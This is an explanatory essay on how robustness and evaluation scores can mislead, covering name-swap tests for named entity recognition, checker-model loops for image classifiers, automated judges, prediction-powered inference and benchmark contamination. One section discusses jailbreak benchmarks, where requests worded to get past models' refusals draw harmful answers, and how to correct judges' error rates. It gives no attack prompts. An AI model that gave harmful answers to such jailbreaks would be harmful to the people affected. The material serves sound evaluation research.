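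The 0.67 is based on only six input texts, so it shouldn't be taken as a general estimate that a third of harmless changes go wrong. Tran attributes some of the low values to the material, such as pieces of computer code that a text judge had to compare. The judge's "same" verdicts also need checking. It gave one to a text that begins "What is the capital of France" and a version that begins "Why did the capital of France". The paper prints only the start of each, but "what" and "why" questions rarely have the same answer. Llama is a better filter than the similarity filter, but it has the same problem, because its verdicts aren't checked against human ratings here.

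A change can also preserve a text's meaning but make the answer key for named entity recognition invalid. One of the 68 changes removes the space between two words. "NewYork" means the same as "New York", but an answer key that labels "New" and "York" as separate words no longer matches the text.

### When robustness belongs to the benchmark

So far a robust model has been one that keeps its score when the change shouldn't matter. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, published in November, make changes that should matter and find that models often keep much of their score anyway. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the change is to delete every noun. They measure the share of above-chance performance that remains:

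R = 100 × (score after the change − chance) / (original score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33%. A model that falls from 90% to 60% therefore has an R of 47.

On MNLI, a widely used benchmark, R was between 36 and 72 for every model that answers directly. On ANLI, for which people wrote questions meant to defeat strong models, it was between 14 and 29. The one model that reasoned before answering scored 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI. Model size made little difference. Testing only on MNLI would have made the direct-answer models seem robust, even though they seem fragile on ANLI.

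The models may have seen MNLI's questions in training, or MNLI's wording may contain clues to the answers. The people who wrote its contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", which remain when the nouns are removed. To test these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from text written after 1 September 2026 and had volunteers check the answers. Some items imitate MNLI's style and others avoid its clues. With the nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the imitations (R from 50 to 75) than on the items without clues (R from 37 to 57). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the items without clues.

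They conclude that robustness on familiar benchmarks of this kind "tells us more about the benchmark than about the model". The new items support this well, because no model can have memorised them. The two styles also differ in other ways, such as length, and most items were checked by only one volunteer, but neither problem obviously explains the reversal.

Named entity recognisers can use a similar shortcut by memorising names that appear in both the training and test data. If a benchmark has many such names, a recogniser can score well from memory, and the drop in its score after the names are replaced partly measures how much the original test relied on memorised names. For a current language model, it isn't clear which names are new. "Bari" was rare in OntoNotes, but it is a well-known Italian city whose name will appear many times in the training data of any model trained on the web.

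### What a valid test needs

RockNER's basic idea of swapping a name for another of the same class is still sound. A version of it that measures how a recogniser handles new names would need the following:

- **Changes drawn before any recogniser under test has seen them.** Researchers who want hard cases can select them with other recognisers, and should also report the score on the full random sample.
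- **An answer key for the changed sentence.** People should mark the names again without seeing the old key, and the paper should state how many sentences they corrected or discarded. A similarity filter can save them work by removing obvious failures first, but it can't replace them.
- **A human score.** In "She wrote to Tavildara", the sentence alone doesn't settle whether Tavildara is a person, a place or an organisation. If people can't tell either, a recogniser's mistake says little about its use of context.
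- **An average over several random swaps.** The worst of 50 is worth reporting too, as long as the paper gives the number of tries.
- **The unchanged sentences, run twice.** This shows how much of the difference would have appeared without any change.
- **Names that are really new**, for instance from places, companies and people that first appeared in print after the model's training ended.

Most of the effort is human work, but this work doesn't have to cover all 8,262 sentences. If a recogniser gets 80% of names right, a random sample of 400 names, each from a different sentence, measures this to within about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall as large as RockNER's.

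## Robustness scores that rest on another model's verdict

People can recheck the labels of a few hundred altered sentences. This is harder when a test makes new images for every model it scores, like the image-classifier test in *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (Zhang et al., 2023). That test uses three frozen models to check whether each altered image still matches its label: CLIP and CoCa, both trained on images and their captions, and ConvNeXt-T-CvSt, an ImageNet classifier trained to resist adversarial changes.

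### Altering an image until the checkers reject it

1. Take a test image and its label, for instance "dog".
2. Use an image generator, VQGAN, to alter the image slightly in a direction that raises the tested classifier's error.
3. Have the three frozen models (the checkers) classify the result.
4. If at least two of them still answer "dog", keep the change and go back to step 2, for up to 50 rounds.
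5. If not, return to the last version that passed and stop.

The *perturbed accuracy* is the share of the final images that the tested classifier labels correctly. Foundation model-oriented robustness (FMR) divides it by the accuracy on the original images:

FMR = 100% × perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy

For the classifier ResNet50 this is 30.59 / 76.26, or 40.11%. The last two rows of the table show ResNet50 after extra training meant to make it more robust.

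| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | FMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 76.26% | 30.59% | 40.11% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.05% | 45.44% | 55.38% |
| Swin | 81.67% | 54.93% | 67.26% |
| ResNet50 with ANT | 76.26% | 30.61% | 40.14% |
| ResNet50 with DAT | 76.57% | 52.57% | 68.66% |

ANT, which trains on images with added noise, raises ResNet50's accuracy on the fixed benchmark ImageNet-C from 39.20% to 50.41% but hardly changes its FMR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ANT merely fits the benchmark. Alternatively, ANT may make the model more robust to noise, which ImageNet-C contains, but not to the style changes that VQGAN makes.

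FMR can also mislead because it is a ratio of two accuracies. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 50% to 40% has an FMR of 80%, while one that falls from 90% to 63% has an FMR of 70%, even though the second is more accurate on both sets. Readers therefore need both accuracies as well as the ratio.

To check whether the results depend on VQGAN, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with four other generators. ResNet50's FMR ranged from 39.7% to 42.4%, and that of the best variant they included ranged from 53.9% to 56.9%. Large differences therefore remain when the generator changes, but the order of ResNet50 and the variants close to it can't be relied on to stay the same.

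The check leaves out Swin and DAT, which have the two highest scores in the table. DAT's omission is more worrying because its training also used a VQGAN to alter images, so it was already trained on this kind of change. Scores also vary between experiments in the paper, so a lead of a few points is little evidence that one model is more robust than another. A ResNet with a clean accuracy of 95.38% on CIFAR-10 has FMRs of 51.7%, 54.2% and 57.8% in three experiments, without explanation.

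### Agreement with the checkers

The loop keeps an altered image in the test only if a majority of the checkers labels it correctly. Zhang and colleagues interpret the tested classifiers' lower accuracy as a robustness gap between them and the foundation models. But the loop searches only for images that the tested classifier gets wrong and the checkers get right.

In another of their experiments, on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks kept 96% of its accuracy on images made to fool an ordinary classifier, but only 66% on images made to fool the resistant classifier itself. A fair comparison of ResNet50 with CLIP would also have to include images altered to raise CLIP's error.

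FMR can't reveal errors that the tested classifier shares with the checkers. If the changes turn the dog into what people would call a wolf, but the checkers and the tested classifier all label it "dog", the test counts the label as correct.

A tested classifier can also score higher because it resembles a checker. In the extreme case, the tested classifier is the only checker. It then labels every accepted image correctly, so its perturbed accuracy is 100%, and with a clean accuracy of 76% its FMR is 132%. With three checkers, the other two can outvote it, but some advantage remains if all three make similar mistakes. Changes that would fool the tested classifier then tend to fool the checkers too, so the loop stops at a milder image. The results for ConvNeXt, which has the same basic design as one of the checkers, show no clear sign of this. Its FMR of 55.38% is slightly below those of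 Twins and Visformer, two other recent classifiers with similar clean accuracy.

The checkers' weaknesses affect the scores of whole categories. When Zhang and colleagues used larger steps, the check passed 95% of the altered dog pictures but only 48% of the altered prim

ate pictures. The tested classifier's robustness score (FMR) was 18% for dogs and 62% for primates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLIP recognises only the easier primate pictures, so only those enter the test. With the usual small steps, the scores were closer, at 18% for dogs and 27% for primates.

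### The case for trusting several checkers

Zhang and colleagues reply that they use several models from different sources and take a majority vote. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which the paper doesn't measure. If three models each wrongly accept 10% of the spoiled images, the majority vote accepts only 2.8% when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when all three accept the same images.

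They also argue mathematically that a bias towards foundation models is preferable to a bias towards a fixed benchmark. The argument treats each dataset as a sample that differs from the true distribution of images by a random error with a mean of zero. A model trained on many datasets averages out these errors, so its estimate has a lower variance than one from a single dataset.

The argument assumes that the errors are independent and average zero, but the checkers may all err in the same direction, as they would if they had all learned from a web with too few pictures of primates. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging can never reduce the variance by more than half, however many datasets there are. The argument also concerns the mean and covariance of the data, so it can't establish whether a particular altered picture still shows a dog.

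Only people can settle whether the altered images still match their labels, and Zhang and colleagues report no human check. Each tested classifier has its own altered images, so a check would need a random sample from each classifier's set. People would name the object without seeing the original picture or its label, and the researcher would then recompute the score on the images that kept their label. A sample of the rejected images would show how many hard but fair pictures the checkers exclude.

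Some of the results would probably still hold. If 10% of ResNet50's altered images no longer showed the right object and it had misclassified all of them, its corrected FMR would be 44.6%. For ResNet50 to match Swin's 67.26%, about 40% of its images would have to be spoiled in this way, and none of Swin's.

### Harm rates for language models

Safety tests of language models depend on frozen models even more. Researchers send a model *jailbreaks*, harmful requests worded to get past its refusals, and report the share that draw a harmful answer. Because no label exists to compare an answer with, a frozen classifier or a language model judges whether it is harmful.

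*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models this way. It began with 264 requests in 11 categories of harm, such as violent crime and privacy. The rate of unsafe answers was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the adversarial versions.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort the measured rate of harmful answers when harm is rare. Suppose the tested model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1% are harmful, and the classifier catches 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 80 harmful answers and 495 harmless ones, giving a measured rate of 5.75%.

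- Of the 100 harmful answers, the classifier flags 80.
- Of the 9,900 harmless answers, it flags 495.

The reported rate is 575 in 10,000, or 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate, and 86% of the flagged answers are harmless. A model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a reported rate of 5%. With these error rates, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%, so a true rate of 50% is reported as 42.5%.

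Real classifiers differ enough to change robustness scores substantially. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares the verdicts of four classifiers with human labels on 596 answers. One is the classifier of HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and the others are small general-purpose language models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy reported in the paper.

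| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Harm rate it would report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| People | | | 45% |

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a researcher can run the arithmetic backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

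In the example, this is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), which recovers the original 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The formula corrects only the average and doesn't show which flagged answers are harmless.

The classifier must flag harmful answers more often than harmless ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that if the two rates are close, the small denominator magnifies every error.

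Researchers must also measure the error rates precisely, especially when harm is rare. If the researcher in the example put the false-alarm rate at 4%, the corrected rate would be 2.3%. At 6%, it would be −0.3%, which is impossible. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one point takes about 1,800 harmless answers with human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. By its analysis, a researcher with a fixed number of human labels would estimate so rare an outcome more precisely by having people label a random sample of the answers directly.

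The human labels may be uncertain too. In Maple and colleagues' study, nine people agreed well on whether 40 of the answers were unsafe (a reliability of 0.88), but one person labelled the rest. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, annotators' agreement on kinds of harm was only 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

#### When the error rates don't carry over

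The hardest condition to meet is that the classifier misjudges harmful answers at the same rate in the tested set as in the labelled set, and likewise for harmless answers. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of harmful answers differs between the two sets, while several other corrections become biased.

The MLCommons results fail this condition. On 859 answers with human labels, the evaluator missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. At that false-alarm rate, even a harmless model would have a reported rate of 37.9%, yet the benchmark's rates are 11.08% and 18.65%. Applied to the 18.65% rate, the formula gives a true rate of −42%. The evaluator must have flagged harmless answers less than half as often in the benchmark as in the labelled set.

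A different share of plain refusals could explain this, since refusals are the easiest harmless answers to recognise. Suppose an evaluator wrongly flags 2% of refusals and 50% of other harmless answers. If refusals make up a quarter of the harmless answers in the labelled set, its false-alarm rate there is 38%. If they make up four fifths in the benchmark, the same evaluator has a false-alarm rate of 11.6%.

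The HarmBench classifier shows the same dependence. It classified 90% of the answers correctly in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), on plain harmful requests, it classified only 45% of one model's answers correctly and at most 58% of another's. The second study used only answers that a different judge had already flagged, which excludes most of the easy refusals. People found 1,437 of these 6,642 answers (22%) harmful, and the study measured accuracy on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The near-chance results therefore show how badly a classifier can do on doubtful answers, but they don't measure its accuracy on all of a model's answers.

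One remedy is to measure the judge model's error rates separately wherever they may differ. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this for each kind of harm and each tested model, using 600 human-labelled answers, and calls the results preliminary.

#### Ranking models by uncorrected rates

Maple and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise and rely more on grades, which compare each model's rate with a reference model's. They argue that this removes part of the error common to all models. The benefit is limited, however, because the grade depends on the ratio of the two rates, and false alarms push that ratio towards 1.

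Suppose the classifier from the earlier example is used to compare a reference model with a true harm rate of 1% and a tested model with a true rate of 4%. It reports rates of 5.75% and 8%, a ratio of 1.4, which is graded "Good". The true ratio is 4, which would be graded "Poor", since that grade starts at 3. Subtracting the rates works better because the shared false alarms cancel, and the reported gap of 2.25 points is three quarters of the true gap.

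### Changing the judge

Without human labels, a researcher can still replace the judge and see whether the score changes. *Robust-U1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for a model that repairs a damaged photograph before answering questions about it. The model's overall score on R-Bench, a benchmark of damaged images, was 0.740 with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, 0.724 with Qwen3-Max and 0.712 with GPT-4o.

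The result clearly doesn't depend on a peculiarity of GPT-3.5-turbo. But a third of the overall score comes from multiple-choice questions, which leave a judge little to decide. The scores varied much more on captions for the most heavily damaged images, where they were 0.764, 0.690 and 0.644.

Tang and colleagues also state that the order of the competing methods stays the same, but they rescored only their own. Robust-U1 probably stays first, since the best competitor scored 0.577 with GPT-3.5-turbo and would need a much higher score from a judge that gave Robust-U1 a lower one. Robust-U1's training rewards both accurate pixels and accurate content, and versions trained without one of these rewards scored 0.726 and 0.724, about 1.5 points below the full model. Robust-U1's own score varies by more than that, with 2.8 points between the highest and lowest judge, so the benefit of each reward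 might depend on which model is the judge.

Three judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its four safety judges were almost unanimous on some kinds of request where people disagreed with them. When three of the judges were wrong about an answer, the accuracy of the fourth fell to as low as 17%. It would have stayed just above 50% if their mistakes had been independent. If GPT-3.5-turbo, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o all favour long answers, for example, all three of Robust-U1's scores are too high. Human ratings of the answers could reveal this, but the 25 people Tang and colleagues recruited rated only the repaired pictures.

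## Checking an automated evaluator against human judgement

In *meta-evaluation*, researchers compare an automated evaluator's scores with human ratings of the same outputs to find out whether the scores are right. Replacing one evaluator with another shows only whether a score depends on the evaluator. The result of a meta-evaluation depends on the evaluator's task, because an evaluator can rank whole systems well and still be useless for choosing between two outputs.

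### Ranking systems and ranking outputs

Suppose five systems each produce 1,000 outputs, and human ratings of each system's outputs have a standard deviation of 10 points. The evaluator scores each output as its system's true average plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 10. The score therefore doesn't reflect differences in quality between outputs of the same system. The last column of the table shows how often the evaluator and people agree on which of two outputs is better, when one comes from system A and the other from the system in that row.

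| System | Average human rating | Average evaluator score | Agreement on pairs of outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 60.3 | |
| B | 62 | 61.8 | 50.6% |
| C | 64 | 64.1 | 52.5% |
| D | 66 | 66.4 | 55.4% |
| E | 68 | 67.7 | 59.2% |

Averaging over 1,000 outputs reduces the random error to about 0.3 points, so the evaluator ranks all five systems correctly. With single outputs, the error isn't averaged out, and agreement is 53% over all ten pairs of systems and exactly 50% for two outputs of the same system. This evaluator would be good enough for a leaderboard but not for picking the best of several candidate translations.

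Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a fairly accurate judge can rank models more accurate than itself in exactly the wrong order. For example, a judge might grade a test of 100 yes-or-no questions by its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model X gets those 80 questions right and 5 of the others, while model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 of the others. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. X therefore scores 95% instead of its true 85%, and Y scores 85% instead of its true 95%.

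Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that had the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It still ranked models on the knowledge test MMLU almost perfectly. The accuracy of a ranking depends less on how many mistakes the judge makes than on whether it makes more of them when judging some systems than others.

### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Researchers usually summarise the agreement between an evaluator and people with a correlation. Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the scores, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs of items that the evaluator and people put in the same order. Without ties, Kendall's τ equals 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1.

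*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five language-model judges with human votes on nine systems, which form 36 pairs. Two judges ordered 34 pairs as people did (τ = 0.889), two ordered 30 (τ = 0.667) and one ordered 21, or 58% (τ = 0.167). A majority vote of all five matched people on 32 pairs, fewer than the best single judges. The low-cost Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with the human votes more closely than the more expensive Opus and Sonnet did.

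For each of the five judges, τ was within the range that random mistakes at the same rate would produce. The mistakes could still be systematic, because a ranking of nine systems is too short to distinguish systematic mistakes from random ones.

The choice of systems also affects the measured agreement. Suppose an evaluator correctly orders 3 of the 6 pairs among the four best systems, which is no better than chance. If the researcher adds four much weaker systems that are easy to rank, the evaluator orders all 22 new pairs correctly. Pairwise accuracy rises from 50% to 89% and τ from 0 to 0.79, although the evaluator is no better at comparing the best systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns about this problem in the evaluation of search engines, where developers mostly need to compare a few strong systems or small variations of one.

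Pairwise accuracy treats a near tie like a clear difference. *Soft pairwise accuracy*, which the recent WMT competitions use, gives partial credit instead. For each pair of systems, it compares two p-values for the claim that one system is better, one from the human ratings and one from the metric:

soft pairwise accuracy = average over pairs of ( 1 − | p from people − p from the metric | )

If people's ratings give a p-value of 0.45 and the metric's give 0.55, both are close to 0.5, which would indicate no preference, and the metric scores 0.90 for the pair even though the two lean in opposite directions. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call this method a heuristic because a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. But the method separates metrics better than τ, which took only 13 different values for 35 metrics on one set of Japanese-English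 translations.

### Disagreement among people

People's inconsistency limits how often an evaluator can agree with them. Suppose each person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect evaluator agrees with one person 90% of the time, and with the majority of three people 97% of the time. So an evaluator that agrees with a single rater 85% of the time does so more often than two raters agree with each other, but it still makes mistakes.

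When one answer is much more common than the other, raw agreement is flattering. If two people each pass 90% of outputs at random, they agree 82% of the time without looking at anything. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 82% agreement is expected by chance, observed agreement of 91% gives a κ of 0.5. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses human agreement as the standard for 54 language-model judges. People had an average κ of 0.801 with one another on 1,994 items. Thirty-six of the judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human ratings, but only 27 of those also passed the comparison based on κ. A judge can pass on correlation and fail on κ by being consistently lenient. If it rates every answer one point higher than people do, its ratings correlate perfectly with theirs but never match them.

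An evaluator and a human can disagree without either being wrong, because some questions have more than one defensible answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies this situation and gives examples in which two measures of agreement contradict each other. A researcher therefore has to choose a measure that suits the evaluator's use, preferably before seeing the results.

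### One figure for all contexts

How well a metric agrees with human raters also depends on whose outputs they rated. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, give a hypothetical example of two metrics that both put outputs in the right order 70% of the time on average. One is right 70% of the time in each of three contexts. The other is right 90% of the time in two of them but only 30% in the third, where reversing its rankings would be more accurate.

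They call the figure for one context the *local metric accuracy* and measure it without human raters:

1. Choose a context, such as the translations from one system.
2. Damage each output, for instance by dropping a word, swapping two words or adding "not".
3. Score the original and the damaged copy with the metric.
4. Count how often the original gets the higher score.

The translation test used 14 metrics and over 150,000 outputs from 62 systems. The accuracy of every metric differed significantly between systems, and so did the ranking of the metrics, so the best metric for one system wasn't always the best for another. The same was true of metrics for recommendation lists. In speech recognition, accuracy differed between speakers, but the ranking stayed largely the same. Deviyani and Diaz suggest that the ranking was stable because a recording usually has one correct transcript, and the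 metrics all count mostly the same errors against it.

With so many outputs, even small differences are statistically significant, so significance is weak evidence of a large effect. Artificial damage is also only a rough substitute for real mistakes. A good translation system seldom drops a word, and dropping one from a bad translation may not make it worse, which probably partly explains why accuracy was lowest for the poorest translations. The kind of damage matters too. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it never detected swapped words, which is why each translation got four randomly chosen kinds of damage.

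A high correlation with human ratings on earlier systems is a reason to try an evaluator on a new one, but the researcher still needs some human ratings of the new system's outputs, because agreement can fall as systems change. GenEval's agreement with human judgement, for example, fell as image generators improved.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

Those ratings can also correct the evaluator's score. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 200, drawn at random from the same source, and pass 70% of them, while the judge passes 78%. The judge is 8 points too lenient on the labelled outputs, so the researcher subtracts 8 points from its score on the rest:

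corrected pass rate = 80% − (78% − 70%) = 72%

This method removes the judge's average error, whatever its cause. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* contrasts it with the correction for known error rates, which models false passes and false fails separately.

The 8 points are themselves an estimate from only 200 outputs. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 10% of the outputs and wrongly fails 2%. Its error on an output is then +1 in 10% of cases, −1 in 2% and 0 in the other 88%, which gives a variance of 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The 10,000 verdicts add a little uncertainty of their own:

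standard error with the judge = √( 0.1136/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/10,000 ) = 2.4 points

standard error from the labels alone = √( 0.7 × 0.3/200 ) = 3.2 points

Without the judge, people would have to label about 360 outputs to get the error down to 2.4 points, so the 10,000 automatic verdicts save them from labelling about 160. Even a million verdicts would leave the error at 2.4 points, because nearly all of it comes from having only 200 human labels.

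The same estimate can be written as the human pass rate plus an adjustment:

corrected pass rate = 70% + λ × (80% − 78%)

With λ = 1 the estimate is 72% again, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The λ that minimises the error depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. Here it is about 0.77, which gives an estimate of 71.5% and makes the 200 labels as informative as about 390. With the ideal λ, even a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to people's can't make the estimate worse, because its weight is 0. In practice the researcher has to estimate λ, which is unreliable with very few labels.

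Gao and colleagues tested PPI on six sets of translations for which people had rated every output. They hid most of the ratings, estimated the difference between two systems from the remaining data, and compared the estimate with the difference computed from all the ratings. Intervals computed from the metric GEMBA alone were very narrow, but only about 30% contained the true difference, when 95% should have. With 20 to 200 human ratings added, PPI's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

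They also show that the share of human ratings an evaluator saves is roughly the square of the correlation between its score differences and people's on the same passages. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the ratings and one of 0.7 saves half. The sign doesn't matter, so a negative correlation saves as many ratings as a positive one of the same size. By this rule, the best language models in the 2026 WMT results would save around half of the ratings and BERTScore about a quarter, though these figures are only approximate because the competition pools its correlations differently.

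Having people rate both systems on the same inputs is also worthwhile. In these data, using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

### The twofold limit

PPI's saving in the worked case is just under half the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving can't exceed half under the following conditions:

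- People and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts.
- The labelled outputs are a random sample, and the method doesn't model which inputs the judge finds hard.
- The estimate has to be right on average, however the judge's mistakes are distributed.
- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the tested model succeeds.

The last condition describes a judge that is no better at judging than the model is at the task. This is stricter than it sounds, because if a model succeeds 90% of the time, a judge that passes every output already agrees with people 90% of the time.

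The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first show that no method meeting these conditions beats PPI with the best λ, which makes each label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. They then show that ρ² is at most one half.

For example, if 900 of 1,000 outputs are good and the judge makes 100 mistakes, its verdicts are most useful when it fails all 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones. Every output it passes is then good, but only half of those it fails are bad. Before the verdict, the variance of a label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards, it is 0 for passes and 0.25 for fails, which are a fifth of the outputs, so the average is 0.05. A set of human labels combined with the judge's verdicts is therefore as informative as a set 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 times as large without them.

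The same argument works in general. Let f be the share of bad outputs, which is at most one half under these conditions. Someone guessing the human label from the judge's verdict can follow the verdict, reverse it, always guess "good" or always guess "bad". Each strategy is wrong for at least a share f of outputs. If the best guess about an output is wrong with probability e, the variance left is e(1 − e), which is at least e/2 because e is never above one half. Since e averages at least f, the average variance left is at least f/2. The original variance is f(1 − f), which is less than f, so more than half of it remains and the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

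This limit doesn't apply to the judge in the worked case, because the judge agrees with people 88% of the time and the model succeeds only 70% of the time. For better judges, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit of 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by the model's. Here ε is 12/30, or 0.4, so the limit is fivefold. The judge still falls just short of doubling the value of the labels, a typical result in their experiments. On MMLU, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled that value only when the strongest models of 2024 judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, GPT-4's verdicts always fell slightly short of doubling it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

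The limit still applies to newer, stronger judges if the models they judge are equally strong. Researchers can avoid it on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator. The limit also applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts, because the proof doesn't depend on who or what the judge is.

### When a public benchmark can measure a model

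So far the labelled outputs have come from inputs that were not used in training. With a public benchmark, the tested model may have seen the questions and their answers during training. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks when such a benchmark can still measure how accurate a model is in use. In Talwar's setting, the evaluator sees only the model's answers to the benchmark questions and assumes nothing about how the model was trained.

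Talwar proves that this is possible only if a small number of inputs account for nearly all use. Suppose the benchmark's questions make up 30% of what users ask. One model answers every question correctly, and another has memorised the benchmark and gets everything else wrong. Their benchmark results are identical, but their true accuracies are 100% and 30%. Any single estimate is off by at least 35 points for one of them, so no analysis of the benchmark answers can guarantee a smaller error.

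If a few inputs cover nearly all use, memorising them is as good as being able to answer them. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot, which has to answer "How much is a monthly pass?" however often the question appeared in its training data. Removing the question from the test because of contamination would make the test less realistic. Similarly, a moderate number of words could test a program that reads English aloud, because in a large collection of Reddit posts, 1,000 words account for nearly three quarters of all word occurrences and 100,000 for nearly 99%.

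An old benchmark that the model may have trained on has to be much larger than a fresh test. Estimating accuracy to within α takes about 1/α² fresh labelled examples. With the old benchmark, it can take about k/α² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, where k is the number of inputs that cover nearly all use. New inputs without labels help in some mathematical tasks, where the evaluator can check the model's answer to one input against its answers to related ones. There is no obvious equivalent for judging translations or images.

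The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't describe what usually happens. Most developers don't build models that fail on everything outside a benchmark, and Talwar notes that older image classifiers scored lower on newly collected photographs but ranked in nearly the same order. A public benchmark may therefore still rank models correctly when its absolute scores are too high.

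An automated evaluator is a trained model, so it may agree with a published set of human ratings because it trained on them. WMT collects new ratings for each competition, which is a good protection against this.

### Where success can be measured directly

Human ratings are the best available standard for whether a translation reads well or a picture looks real. For many other outputs, they are only another proxy. For example, nobody can tell by looking at a designed protein whether it will bind to its target, but a laboratory can measure this.

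Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023), in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, used the structure-prediction networks AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold to assess whether a designed protein would fold and bind its target as intended. Choosing designs by these predictions raised the share that worked in the laboratory nearly tenfold.

That is strong evidence that the predictions are useful for choosing what to test, but it doesn't make them a measure of success. If 1 design in 100 binds without the filter, a tenfold improvement means that 10 in every 100 designs that pass the filter bind, and the other 90 still fail. A team that reported the share of its designs passing the filter as its success rate would greatly overstate that rate.

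PPI works here too, with laboratory measurements in place of human labels. But laboratories normally test only the designs with the best predictions, and the networks' error on those designs is weak evidence of their error on the rest. To correct the predicted success rate of a whole collection, a laboratory would have to use some of its tests on designs chosen at random, including ones it expects to fail.
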